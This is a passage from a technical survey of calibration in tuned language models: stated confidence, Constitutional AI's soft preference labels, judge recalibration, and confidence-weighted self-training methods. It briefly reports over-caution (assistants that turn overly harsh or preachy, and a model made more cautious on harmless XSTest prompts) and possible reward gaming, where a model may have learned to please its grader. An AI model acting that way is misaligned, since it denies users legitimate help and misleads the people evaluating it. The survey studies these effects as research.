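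If tuning distorts a model's probabilities, a developer might ask the model for a percentage instead. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that this worked well. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, on science exam questions from SciQ, and on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.078 for the model's own probabilities. On SciQ the figures were 0.201 and 0.219, and on TruthfulQA they were 0.350 and 0.445.

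Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, helped more. When GPT-4 gave four guesses, ECE fell to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues compare this with a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before giving a percentage did not help.

Most of the models in this comparison didn't expose their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed as the probability. Their result therefore shows that stated confidence beat sample agreement. Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence had lower calibration error in small Qwen2.5 models, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The older results show signs of the same trade-off. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, calibration error (ECE) fell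 from 0.151 with agreement to 0.071 with stated confidence, but a measure of how much accuracy improves when the model answers only its most confident questions also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793.

The newer results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are much less favourable to stated confidence. In the chat format, their six tuned models had an average ECE of 0.61 for stated percentages, 0.29 for P(True) and 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters. Stated percentages were worse than P(True) in every model. They were also worse after tuning than before, when their average ECE was 0.39.

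Part of the contrast comes from the tests' designs. Tian and colleagues asked for confidence only in answers the model had proposed, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which were wrong. A model that always states 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.65 on the four-option test, but an ECE of 0 on its own answers if 90% of them were right. The four-option test shows that tuned models rarely state low confidence in a wrong answer they are given. Filtering a model's own answers is closer to the setup in *Just Ask for Calibration*.

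Stated confidence has a poor record at ranking answers by correctness. In Leng and colleagues' comparisons with Llama 3 8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 after plain PPO. If the developer can read token probabilities, P(True) and similar self-evaluations are the better choice. If only text is available, asking for several guesses with a probability for each is likely to give a more accurate level of confidence than asking for a single percentage, but neither method guarantees a useful ranking.

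### Current frontier models

Almost all of these measurements come from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, or from commercial models several generations old. Outsiders can't repeat the before-and-after comparison on the strongest commercial models because the companies don't release the base versions. The review of nine model families by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed that the companies don't publish their own calibration figures either.

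Some companies publish how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A developer can't derive a confidence threshold from these results or tell whether preference tuning caused the change.

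## Constitutional AI: preference labels taken from a model's probabilities

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant on preference labels that came from a language model's probabilities. They wanted to make the assistant harmless without asking people to judge harmful responses. People still compared responses for helpfulness, but a second language model, the feedback model, compared them for harmlessness by applying a short list of written principles, the "constitution" of the title. This worked well with a pretrained feedback model. When the researchers switched to a model tuned with RLHF and had it reason step by step, its probabilities became so extreme that they had to limit them by hand.

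### From two probabilities to a label

An early version of the assistant wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response. The feedback model then received the conversation, a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues took the model's probabilities of writing "(A)" and "(B)" next and rescaled them to add up to 1. If (A) had a probability of 0.45 and (B) had 0.15, the label was 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B).

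Constitutional AI trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on 182,831 labels produced this way and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

Bai and colleagues expected the labels to be fairly well calibrated, because Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration on multiple-choice questions. Bai and colleagues' own test comparisons supported this for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Using the probabilities directly, as soft labels, gave much better results than rounding them to 0 and 1, as hard labels. They suspected that calibration was the reason, which is plausible, but they describe the improvement only qualitatively. Soft labels are also less extreme than hard ones, which could help even if the probabilities were inaccurate.

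In a second version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues used an RLHF model here because it wrote better reasoning. The model usually named the better option in its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the labels to 20–80%, turning every probability above 80% into 80% and every one below 20% into 20%. This helped slightly. Clamping to 40–60% helped more, and they used that range for their main results.

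### The reward gap behind each label

The preference model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption in preference training, the gap $g = r_A - r_B$ determines the probability that A is the preferred response:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

With a label $p$ for A, the cross-entropy loss and its slope are

$$L(g) = -p \ln \sigma(g) - (1-p)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(g)\bigr), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - p$$

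The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so each label asks for a particular gap:

$$g^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Label for the preferred response | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 1 (hard label) | no finite value |

A label of 0.99 trains the preference model to score the two responses 11 times as far apart as a label of 0.6 does. Little in the later training would shrink that gap. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the score itself as the reward in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Constitutional AI reused their reinforcement learning settings. Their penalty for moving away from the original model had a strength of only 0.001, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

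Large gaps do harm mainly because the same preference model also scores helpfulness. If harmlessness were the only goal, multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best response unchanged. Suppose a stern lecture is slightly more harmless than a nuanced answer, but the nuanced answer scores one point higher on helpfulness. If the feedback model's label for the lecture is 0.6, the lecture gains 0.41 points and loses overall. If the label is 0.99, it gains 4.6 points and wins. Near-certain labels let a small difference in harmlessness outweigh a real difference in helpfulness. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their observation that assistants trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases telling users that they were valued and cared for.

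Human preference labels are usually hard too, but the earlier Anthropic work found that preference models trained on human helpfulness labels were very well calibrated. This is probably because people disagree. If three in four people prefer A in similar pairs, the average label is 0.75 and the score gap settles near 1.10. A single feedback model is more likely to make the same choice every time, so its hard labels contain little of this disagreement.

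The same averaging can protect against an overconfident feedback model, but only if its mistakes are random. Suppose it gives 0.99 to its choice every time and is right in 75% of similar pairs. The labels for the better response then average 0.745, so the preference model learns a gap of 1.07, close to the correct one. But if the feedback model always favours the longer response, the preference model learns to score the longer response 4.6 higher, even when it is worse. *ABC-Align* (2026) argues that AI judges' mistakes are mostly consistent in this way, so collecting more labels does not average them away.

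Clamping limits the damage from extreme probabilities but discards most of the information in them. When nearly all the probabilities lie outside the 40–60% range, nearly all the labels become 0.4 or 0.6. A pair that the feedback model put at 0.65 gets the same label as one it put at 0.999, so the preference model is trained on which response the feedback model chose but not on how confident that choice was.

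Clamping the labels to 40–60% does not necessarily restore calibration. If a feedback model chooses correctly 80% of the time, the probabilities it gives its choices should average 80%, which is above the clamp's limit of 60%. Anthropic's largest models were right on well over 90% of an earlier, easier set of comparisons. Accuracy on the training pairs may have been much lower, because two responses from the same assistant are harder to tell apart. The clamp may still have worked best because it weakened the pressure towards harmlessness, even if its labels were too close to 50%.

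### Reasoning or preference tuning?

Bai and colleagues introduced the RLHF model, step-by-step reasoning and a conversational prompt at the same time. They attribute the extreme probabilities to the reasoning, but preference tuning and the chat format also make models overconfident, so either could have contributed. Separating the causes would take two more tests, one with the RLHF model answering directly and one with the pretrained model reasoning first.

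Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran part of this comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They gave the same tuned judges the same pairs of responses with and without reasoning, and measured how widely each judge spread its probability over the possible verdicts. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 with reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

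Reasoning alone therefore sharpens a judge's probabilities, as Bai and colleagues believed. But GPT-4o was almost certain before it wrote any reasoning. With two possible verdicts, its standard deviation of 0.065 corresponds to a probability of about 99.6% for one of them, compared with about 89% for Llama. The comparison has no base models, so it can't show how much of GPT-4o's certainty came from tuning.

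Dropping the reasoning can make the choices worse. When Wang and colleagues used the full probabilities to pick the better response, Llama was right 68.6% of the time without reasoning and 74.2% with it, while GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. A small judge may need to reason to choose well, even though its probabilities are then a worse measure of how close the choice was.

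Bai and colleagues also mention sampling several chains of reasoning for each label and averaging the verdicts. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with Gemma 2 9B as the judge. The vote share had an ECE of 0.140 with 10 samples and 0.137 with 30, both slightly worse than the 0.129 for token probabilities without reasoning. For that judge, extra sampling would have taken far more compute than a clamp and still left the labels overconfident.

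### Soft labels since 2022

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) took soft labels from instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM 2 that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The model reasoned about each pair of responses first, and the label came from the probabilities it then gave to "1" and "2". The researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. If the model gives 0.99 to whichever response comes first, the averaged label is 0.5, so the preference model doesn't learn to score either response higher because of its position.

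People preferred the resulting summaries exactly half the time when comparing them with those of an assistant trained on human labels. The AI labels were evidently good enough for this task, but the study can't show whether the probabilities helped. Lee and colleagues rounded the labels to 0 or 1 before comparing them with human choices, so the comparison measured accuracy but not calibration.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) brought soft labels into DPO. An existing variant, conservative DPO, uses the cross-entropy loss above, so training stops widening the gap between two responses once it matches the label. The new method, GDPO, uses the label to set the strength of the training signal instead. With $\Delta$ again as DPO's margin between the two responses, its loss is

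$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(2p-1)\,\Delta\bigr)$$

The factor $2p-1$ is 0 for a label of 0.5, 0.2 for 0.6 and 0.98 for 0.99. Pairs that the judge rates as equal therefore have no effect, and near-certain pairs count almost as much as in ordinary DPO.

On a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, GDPO's plans beat GPT-4's in 72% of comparisons, ordinary DPO's in 66% and conservative DPO's in only 36%. PaLM 2 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the scores partly measure how well each method matched that model's preferences. Conservative DPO did worst here even though it was the best, on average, at predicting which response the judge would prefer, so matching a judge's probabilities closely does not guarantee better writing.

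GDPO's advantage also depends on having some moderate labels. On the standard preference datasets, PaLM 2's labels clustered between 0.95 and 1, so close to hard labels that GDPO is nearly the same as ordinary DPO. The pairs may have been that easy, or PaLM 2 may have been overconfident. The researchers therefore built new datasets with closer pairs. *SP^2DPO* (2026) instead takes the strength of each pair from a language model's written assessment. Under one version of its prompt, the model should choose weak enforcement when the differences are minor or ambiguous.

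AI feedback has spread beyond pairwise labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a move towards rubric-based rewards, where a judge scores a response against a list of criteria. The token probabilities that the 2022 method needs have also become harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them to outside users and Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro, so GPT is the only one of the three families that still does.

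Hsiao instead asked judges to state their confidence, warning them that they had been overconfident and telling them to argue for both verdicts before deciding. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether texts were faithful to their sources, this prompt cut its calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Hsiao tested the judges as evaluators, so it is still unclear whether their stated confidence would make good training labels.

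### Does anyone recalibrate the judge?

Few developers seem to calibrate the model probabilities they use for training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compares eight earlier methods that turn a model's probabilities into rewards. Two of them calibrated the probabilities, but neither used them for reinforcement learning on responses that a language model generated during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor also found no calibration results for the AI judges in the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

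Recalibration improves the judges themselves. Li and colleagues compared raw token probabilities with two alternatives. One was temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, and the other was further training that rewards accurate probabilities.

| Judge and method | ECE | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, raw | 0.129 | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, temperature scaling | 0.083 | 81% |
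| Gemma 2 9B, further training | 0.088 | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, raw | 0.210 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, temperature scaling | 0.153 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further training | 0.102 | 86% |

Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but barely changed the choices, while further training improved both. The "majority" comes from ten votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a range of personas, so these judges learned to match another model's preferences rather than people's.

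Other researchers use human labels to correct the model's choices rather than its confidence. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI preferences as hard labels and corrects their bias with a smaller set of human labels. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a small classifier on judges' internal activations. On comparisons where the worse response looks better, 50 judges agreed with people 46% of the time, while the classifier agreed 85% of the time. The classifier also gave better labels for DPO. But on Anthropic's human preference data, the closest match to the 2022 setting, it reached only 56%, slightly below the judges' 58% when the researchers averaged over both orders of the responses.

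Agnihotri and Kapoor went further and trained a model on a recalibrated judge. Their judge estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and this probability is the reward. They fitted two numbers that rescale the judge's log-odds, using 1,024 answers already known to be right or wrong. They did the same for an ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. For that judge, the correction lowers a raw probability of 0.9 to 0.69.

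Qwen3 1.7B improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a mathematics test when trained with the paper's own judge as the reward, and to 75.5% with the ordinary judge. Training with an answer key gave 76.9%. The paper's judge had about half the calibration error on the answers that Qwen wrote during training (0.074 against 0.141), but the difference between the two trained models was within the noise. Both judges had been recalibrated, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without recalibration.

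The correction was also less accurate on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that Qwen mostly failed, their judge gave Qwen's answers an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% were right. They suggest refitting the two numbers on about a hundred answers to hard problems, each already known to be right or wrong.

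## Filtering and weighting training data by the model's confidence

Constitutional AI used a model's probabilities as labels for comparing two responses. A larger group of methods uses confidence to decide which of its own answers a model should train on. The developer samples several answers to each question and computes a confidence for each, usually the share of samples that give the same answer or the probability of its tokens. They can then discard answers below a threshold, pair more confident answers with less confident ones to the same question as preferred and rejected examples, or give confident answers more weight in training. Several methods combine these steps.

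*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which popularised majority voting over sampled chains of reasoning, suggested that the votes could estimate uncertainty and help produce training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues then tried this with PaLM 540B, a base model from Google, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They sampled 32 chains of reasoning for each question, found the most common answer, and trained the model on every chain that reached it.

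They set no threshold on these questions, but the procedure weights them by confidence all the same. If 30 of the 32 chains agree, the question supplies 30 training examples, and if only 10 agree, it supplies 10. With $v_q$ as the majority's vote share on question $q$ and $\bar L_q$ as the average loss on the chains that reached the majority answer, the total loss is

$$\sum_q 32\, v_q\, \bar L_q$$

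Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single chain of reasoning, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a majority vote over 32 chains. Vote share was a good weight for this model because, when Huang, Gu and colleagues plotted it against accuracy on the training questions, it was well calibrated, and wrong majorities usually had few votes. But the training also changed the model's confidence. The best sampling temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.2, which they attributed to lower entropy in the trained model's outputs. A threshold chosen before the training might therefore not suit a second round of training.

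### Two ways for a filter to fail

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. Half have a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of those are right. The other half have a confidence of 0.5, and 50% of those are right. Preference tuning could then either raise the scores to 0.99 and 0.85, without changing their order, or give 125 of the wrong answers in the second group the same score as the first group.

| Scores | Kept by a threshold of 0.8 | Kept by the best threshold | Wrong share of the weight |
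|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning (0.9 and 0.5) | 500, of which 90% right | 500, of which 90% right | 24% |
| Level raised (0.99 and 0.85) | 1,000, of which 70% right | 500, of which 90% right | 28% |
| 125 wrong answers move up to 0.9 | 625, of which 72% right | 625, of which 72% right | 29% |

A threshold of 0.9 restores the original selection when only the overall confidence level rises, but no threshold can restore it when wrong answers move up to the same scores as the right answers around them. In that case, 72% of the answers the filter keeps are right, compared with 67% of those it discards, so filtering hardly improves on keeping everything. AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.53, about as far as *The Alignment Paradox* found for semantic entropy after tuning.

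The last column is for a developer who keeps all the answers and weights each by its confidence. Without weights, the wrong share would be 30%. As in the earlier example with ten answers, inflated scores remove most of the benefit, and mapping them back restores it. Wrong answers that move up also remove most of the benefit, but no mapping can restore it.

### Vote share as a filter and a weight

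Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, use vote share to filter, rank and weight. They sample $k$ responses to a question and pair one that has the most common answer, $y^+$, with one that has the least common answer, $y^-$. They keep the pair only if $y^+$ has enough votes, and train with a version of DPO in which each pair has the weight

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

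where $V$ counts the votes for a response's answer. With eight responses, a split of six votes to one gives a weight of 0.63, and a split of four to two gives 0.25. The same weight applies to an added term that raises the probability of the preferred response directly.

For mathematics, Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, because Meta might have trained the tuned version on the answers to these problems. Two rounds of training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for a similar method that used the correct answers. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% for the method that used the correct answers. They also trained the tuned version on logic puzzles, which raised the share it solved from 11.6% to 18.1%.

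The weight itself helped a little. Training on the same pairs without it gave 62.6% on GSM8K and 18.7% on MATH after two rounds. The weighted loss did better in all but one case in the paper's table, although the paper states that it won in every case. The exception was when the models answered MATH questions by a vote over eight samples, where the second-round model trained without weights scored 25.6% and the weighted one 24.6%.

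The choice of threshold mattered more. This is what happened in the first round on MATH:

| Votes required | Accuracy gap between preferred and rejected | Training pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

The pairs get cleaner with every increase in the threshold, so vote share does rank this base model's answers. A threshold of 50% worked best here. The method trains without an answer key, but Prasad and colleagues had used a small set of questions with known answers to choose that threshold.

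Vote shares rose with each round of training, as Huang, Gu and colleagues' temperature result would suggest. Prasad and colleagues therefore raised the threshold in the second round, to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. They also ran short of rejected responses, because there is nothing to reject when all eight samples agree. To find some, they sampled eight more at a higher temperature. A model that preference tuning has already made repetitive is likely to cause the same shortage in the first round.

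### Ranking responses by probability

Vote share gives the same score to every response with the same answer, even if some of them reasoned badly. Scores from token probabilities can separate such responses. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, generate ten responses to a question by starting each from a different one of the ten most probable first tokens. They then find the final answer in each response and measure

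$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\right)$$

where the answer has $M$ tokens, and $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable token at each step. They rank the responses by $c$ and use the ranking as preference data, either to train a reward model for PPO or directly in DPO. The method, RLSF, has no threshold and ignores the size of the differences in confidence. It needs only the right order among responses to the same question.

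The rankings were of some use for training reward models. Two reward models trained on them picked the better response in 76% and 81% of the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, compared with 97% for the best reward models trained on labelled preferences.

The results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that RLSF restores calibration. The starting models were already tuned, except for Phi-2, which Microsoft released without instruction or preference tuning.

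| Starting model and test | Accuracy, before and after PPO | ECE before | ECE after PPO | ECE after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54%, 61% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97%, 97% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 86%, 88% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98%, 99% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 54%, 59% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
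| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79%, 78% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With DPO, calibration got worse in five of the six comparisons. With PPO, it improved clearly on the two multiple-choice tests and barely changed on most of the mathematics. Neither of the clear improvements is good evidence that RLSF reduces overconfidence. Gemma 2 was right on 97% of the ARC Easy questions, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most three percentage points. Its ECE of 0.16 therefore means that it was mostly underconfident, and raising its confidence was the right correction. If Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose only from 80% to 81%, and its ECE fell because it got more answers right.

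A reward for confidence also strengthens habits unrelated to accuracy. Van Niekerk and colleagues applied RLSF to Gemma 2 with prompts from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the model became more cautious. They warn that the same training might strengthen harmful tendencies in a model that has them.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, score the reasoning as well as the answer. On graduate-level science questions, they found that chains of reasoning with a high vote share often contained errors even when the final answer was right. Their method, CORE-PO, asks the model whether the reasoning $r$ is correct and whether the answer $a$ is correct given that reasoning. It multiplies the two values of P(True):

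$$C(r, a) = C(r)\, C(a \mid r)$$

DPO then trains the model to prefer whichever of two responses scores higher. Overrating both by the same amount does no harm, because only their order matters.

CORE-PO started from two tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and raised their accuracy by 1.3 to 6.9 percentage points across four benchmarks. It did better than training on vote share in six of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.2 points, and tied or did slightly worse on the hardest MATH problems. These results fit Taubenfeld and colleagues' finding that P(True) is good at ranking responses to the same question, although the gains are small.

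### Weighting by a judge's confidence

In the methods so far, the confidence belongs to the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, use the confidence of the judge instead. In their method, COSE, one model writes questions, checks that they are sound, answers them and grades the answers. The checking step gives each question a quality score $v$ from 0 to 1, with confidence $c_V$. The grading step gives each answer a score that serves as its reward, with confidence $c_J$. The weight of an answer in the PPO update is

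$$w = \text{clip}(v\, c_V\, c_J,\ 0.1,\ 1)$$

The clip keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1, so even the most doubtful answer has some effect on training. In one of the paper's examples, a sound question and a confident grade ($v = 0.78$, $c_V = 0.91$, $c_J = 0.94$) give a weight of 0.67. In another, the judge partly accepts a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.31, and the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

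All four starting models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and had already been tuned. The paper calls them "base models", but this only means that they had not yet gone through COSE. The largest reported gains are hard to believe. Qwen3 0.6B went from 44% to 95% on MMLU, a score that would be remarkable for a model many times its size. GPT-4.1 nano graded those answers, so the trained model may have learned to write in a way that this grader accepts. On programming problems, which were graded by automatic tests, the same model improved from 44.1% to 48.3%, and the other three gained about one point or less.

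The programming results are also the best evidence that the weights have an effect. Llama 3.2 3B solved 54.0% of the problems before training and 54.5% after COSE. When COSE was run without the weights, so that the model trained on its own verdicts at full strength, the score fell to 50.4%.

It is less clear that confidence deserves the credit. COSE measures confidence at each token as

$$c_t = 1 - \frac{H(P_t)}{\log |\mathcal V|}$$

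where $H(P_t)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and then averages over the verdict. Dividing by the logarithm of the whole vocabulary makes nearly every score high. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the judge is split evenly between two of them. The entropy is 0.69, the logarithm is 11.9, and the confidence is 0.94. The score of 0.31 in the paper's example would require a judge that was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among more than 3,000 tokens. In ordinary use, most of the variation in $w$ probably comes from the quality score $v$, and the comparison without weights seems to have removed $v$ as well.

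Wei and colleagues also tried four other measures of confidence on Qwen3 0.6B, and average scores on general reasoning stayed between 84.8% and 85.4%. They take this to mean that COSE doesn't depend on a perfect measure, but scores would also barely change if confidence contributed little. They acknowledge that a judge that is confidently wrong still gets a high weight, so COSE gives little protection against the kind of error preference tuning makes more common.

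### Three biases when a model rewards itself

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied why models that reward their own answers do worse than models trained with an answer key. They measured three biases in the rewards. Suppose a model gives eight answers to each of two questions and gets a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the majority. On the first question, all eight answers are right, and all are rewarded. On the second, six answers share the same mistake and are rewarded, while the two right answers are not.

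| Bias | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \lvert r_i - r_i^*\rvert$ | 0.5 |
| Coupling to the model | $1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \lvert r_i - \tilde r_i\rvert$ | 1 |
| Skew | $\frac{FN}{FP} - \frac{a}{1-a}$ | −1.33 |

Here $G$ is the number of answers, $r_i$ is the reward that answer $i$ gets, $r_i^*$ is the reward it should get, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reward that the model's own votes alone would give. Noise is 0.5 because every reward on the second question is wrong. Coupling is 1, its maximum, because only the model's own votes affect the rewards. For the skew, $FN$ is the reward withheld from right answers, $FP$ is the reward given to wrong ones, and $a$ is the model's accuracy. If the errors fell on right and wrong answers at the same rate, $FN/FP$ would be 10/6, because ten of the sixteen answers are right. It is actually 2/6, so the errors are mostly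 rewards given to wrong answers.

Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, a tuned model, on synthetic arithmetic with majority rewards, and used the true answers to correct some of the reward errors during training. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Correcting every reward withheld from a right answer raised this to 74.8%, and correcting every reward given to a wrong answer raised it to 96.0%. Part of the difference may come from the number of errors of each kind, but rewarding wrong answers also did more harm in a separate experiment that held the total amount of noise constant.

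Their repair, RLER, trains two copies of the model on different questions and pools their votes. The reward for an answer is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, s + \alpha\, h$$

where $s$ is the answer's share of the pooled votes, $h$ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is the pooled confidence in the majority answer. If $\alpha$ and the majority's vote share are both 0.6, the majority answer gets 0.84, and a rival with 30% of the votes gets 0.12. RLER also trains on fewer copies of the majority answer when $\alpha$ is low. At the end, it merges the two models into one.

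| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy on six tests | Right at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Majority reward | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Vote share as the reward | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that its developers pretrained further on mathematics. With a tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RLER raised average accuracy from 13.5% to 16.2%, compared with 14.1% when training rewarded majority answers and 17.3% when it rewarded correct answers. The last column of the table shows that models trained on their own votes found a right answer to fewer questions, even though their average accuracy rose. RLER avoided most of that loss.

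RLER reduces the coupling but doesn't remove it. Both copies start from the same weights, so they start with whatever errors the original model had. At the stages of training that Tan and colleagues report, the pooled majority was at most five percentage points more accurate than the average single copy. Pooling helps most with errors on which the copies disagree, but a tuned model often repeats its confident errors in every sample.

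### Which failure the evidence resembles

The published results for these methods don't compare the same model's pseudo-labels before and after preference tuning. The accuracies do show whether a higher confidence threshold still selects better answers, which makes it possible to tell whether confidence has only risen overall or has become worse at ranking answers.

On mathematics, confidence mostly appears to be raised overall while still helping to separate correct answers from wrong ones. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, each higher confidence threshold gave cleaner pairs, though they used a base model. *MILES* (2026), a method that builds a memory of instructions from a model's own attempts at problems, gives similar evidence for GPT-4.1 mini, a tuned model. On every benchmark, majority answers that passed its agreement filter were more accurate than majority answers across all questions.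 Removing the confident but wrong examples from training on a competition mathematics test left accuracy about the same, so the errors that passed the filter did little harm there.

Even on mathematics, a model's confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. Tan and colleagues' counts imply that the winning answer received, on average, 76% of the pooled votes when it was right and 62% when it was wrong. A threshold between those figures would help, but many wrong answers would still pass it.

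On science and factual questions, the evidence looks more like damage to how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. GPT-4.1's samples often agreed on wrong answers to Ding's science questions, and *The Alignment Paradox* found that confidence estimated from repeated samples ranked answers to short factual questions at close to chance.

The form of the answers may explain much of this difference. Wrong calculations can end in many different numbers, so they seldom agree by accident. Wrong answers agree more often on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options, and on factual questions, where a false belief gives the same wrong answer every time. In Prasad and colleagues' tests, votes tracked correctness most closely on the logic puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.68 on MATH, even though only the puzzle model had been tuned. Each puzzle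 answer is a whole table of names and attributes, and two faulty attempts rarely produce the same table.

More samples or more questions won't repair a damaged ranking. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes majorities that are wrong because the sample was too small from those that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Drawing more samples per question reduces only the first kind. The paper also proves a bound on the trained model's error, and the part of the bound that comes from systematically wrong labels need not shrink as training data grows.

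Repeated self-training alone can shift a model's overall confidence level. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) measured calibration after five rounds, using a temperature fitted before the first. With ordinary self-training, ECE for an 8-billion-parameter model was still below 0.09. When half of the model's own outputs were replaced with reference data, a common safeguard, ECE was 0.225, and refitting the temperature reduced it to 0.075. This is consistent with a shift in the overall confidence level, although ECE doesn't measure whether the ranking also got worse.

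### What a filter loses with the hard questions

A stricter filter leaves fewer but more accurate labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) therefore reports the accuracy of the retained labels and the coverage, the share of examples the filter keeps, at each threshold. In the example with 1,000 answers, a threshold of 0.8 gives 90% accuracy and 50% coverage before tuning. It also discards 250 right answers, more than a third of the total, all from the group that was harder for the model.

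Those are often the questions from which a model could learn most. COSE replays past questions in proportion to

$$v\, c_V \max\bigl(4p(1-p),\ 0.1\bigr)$$

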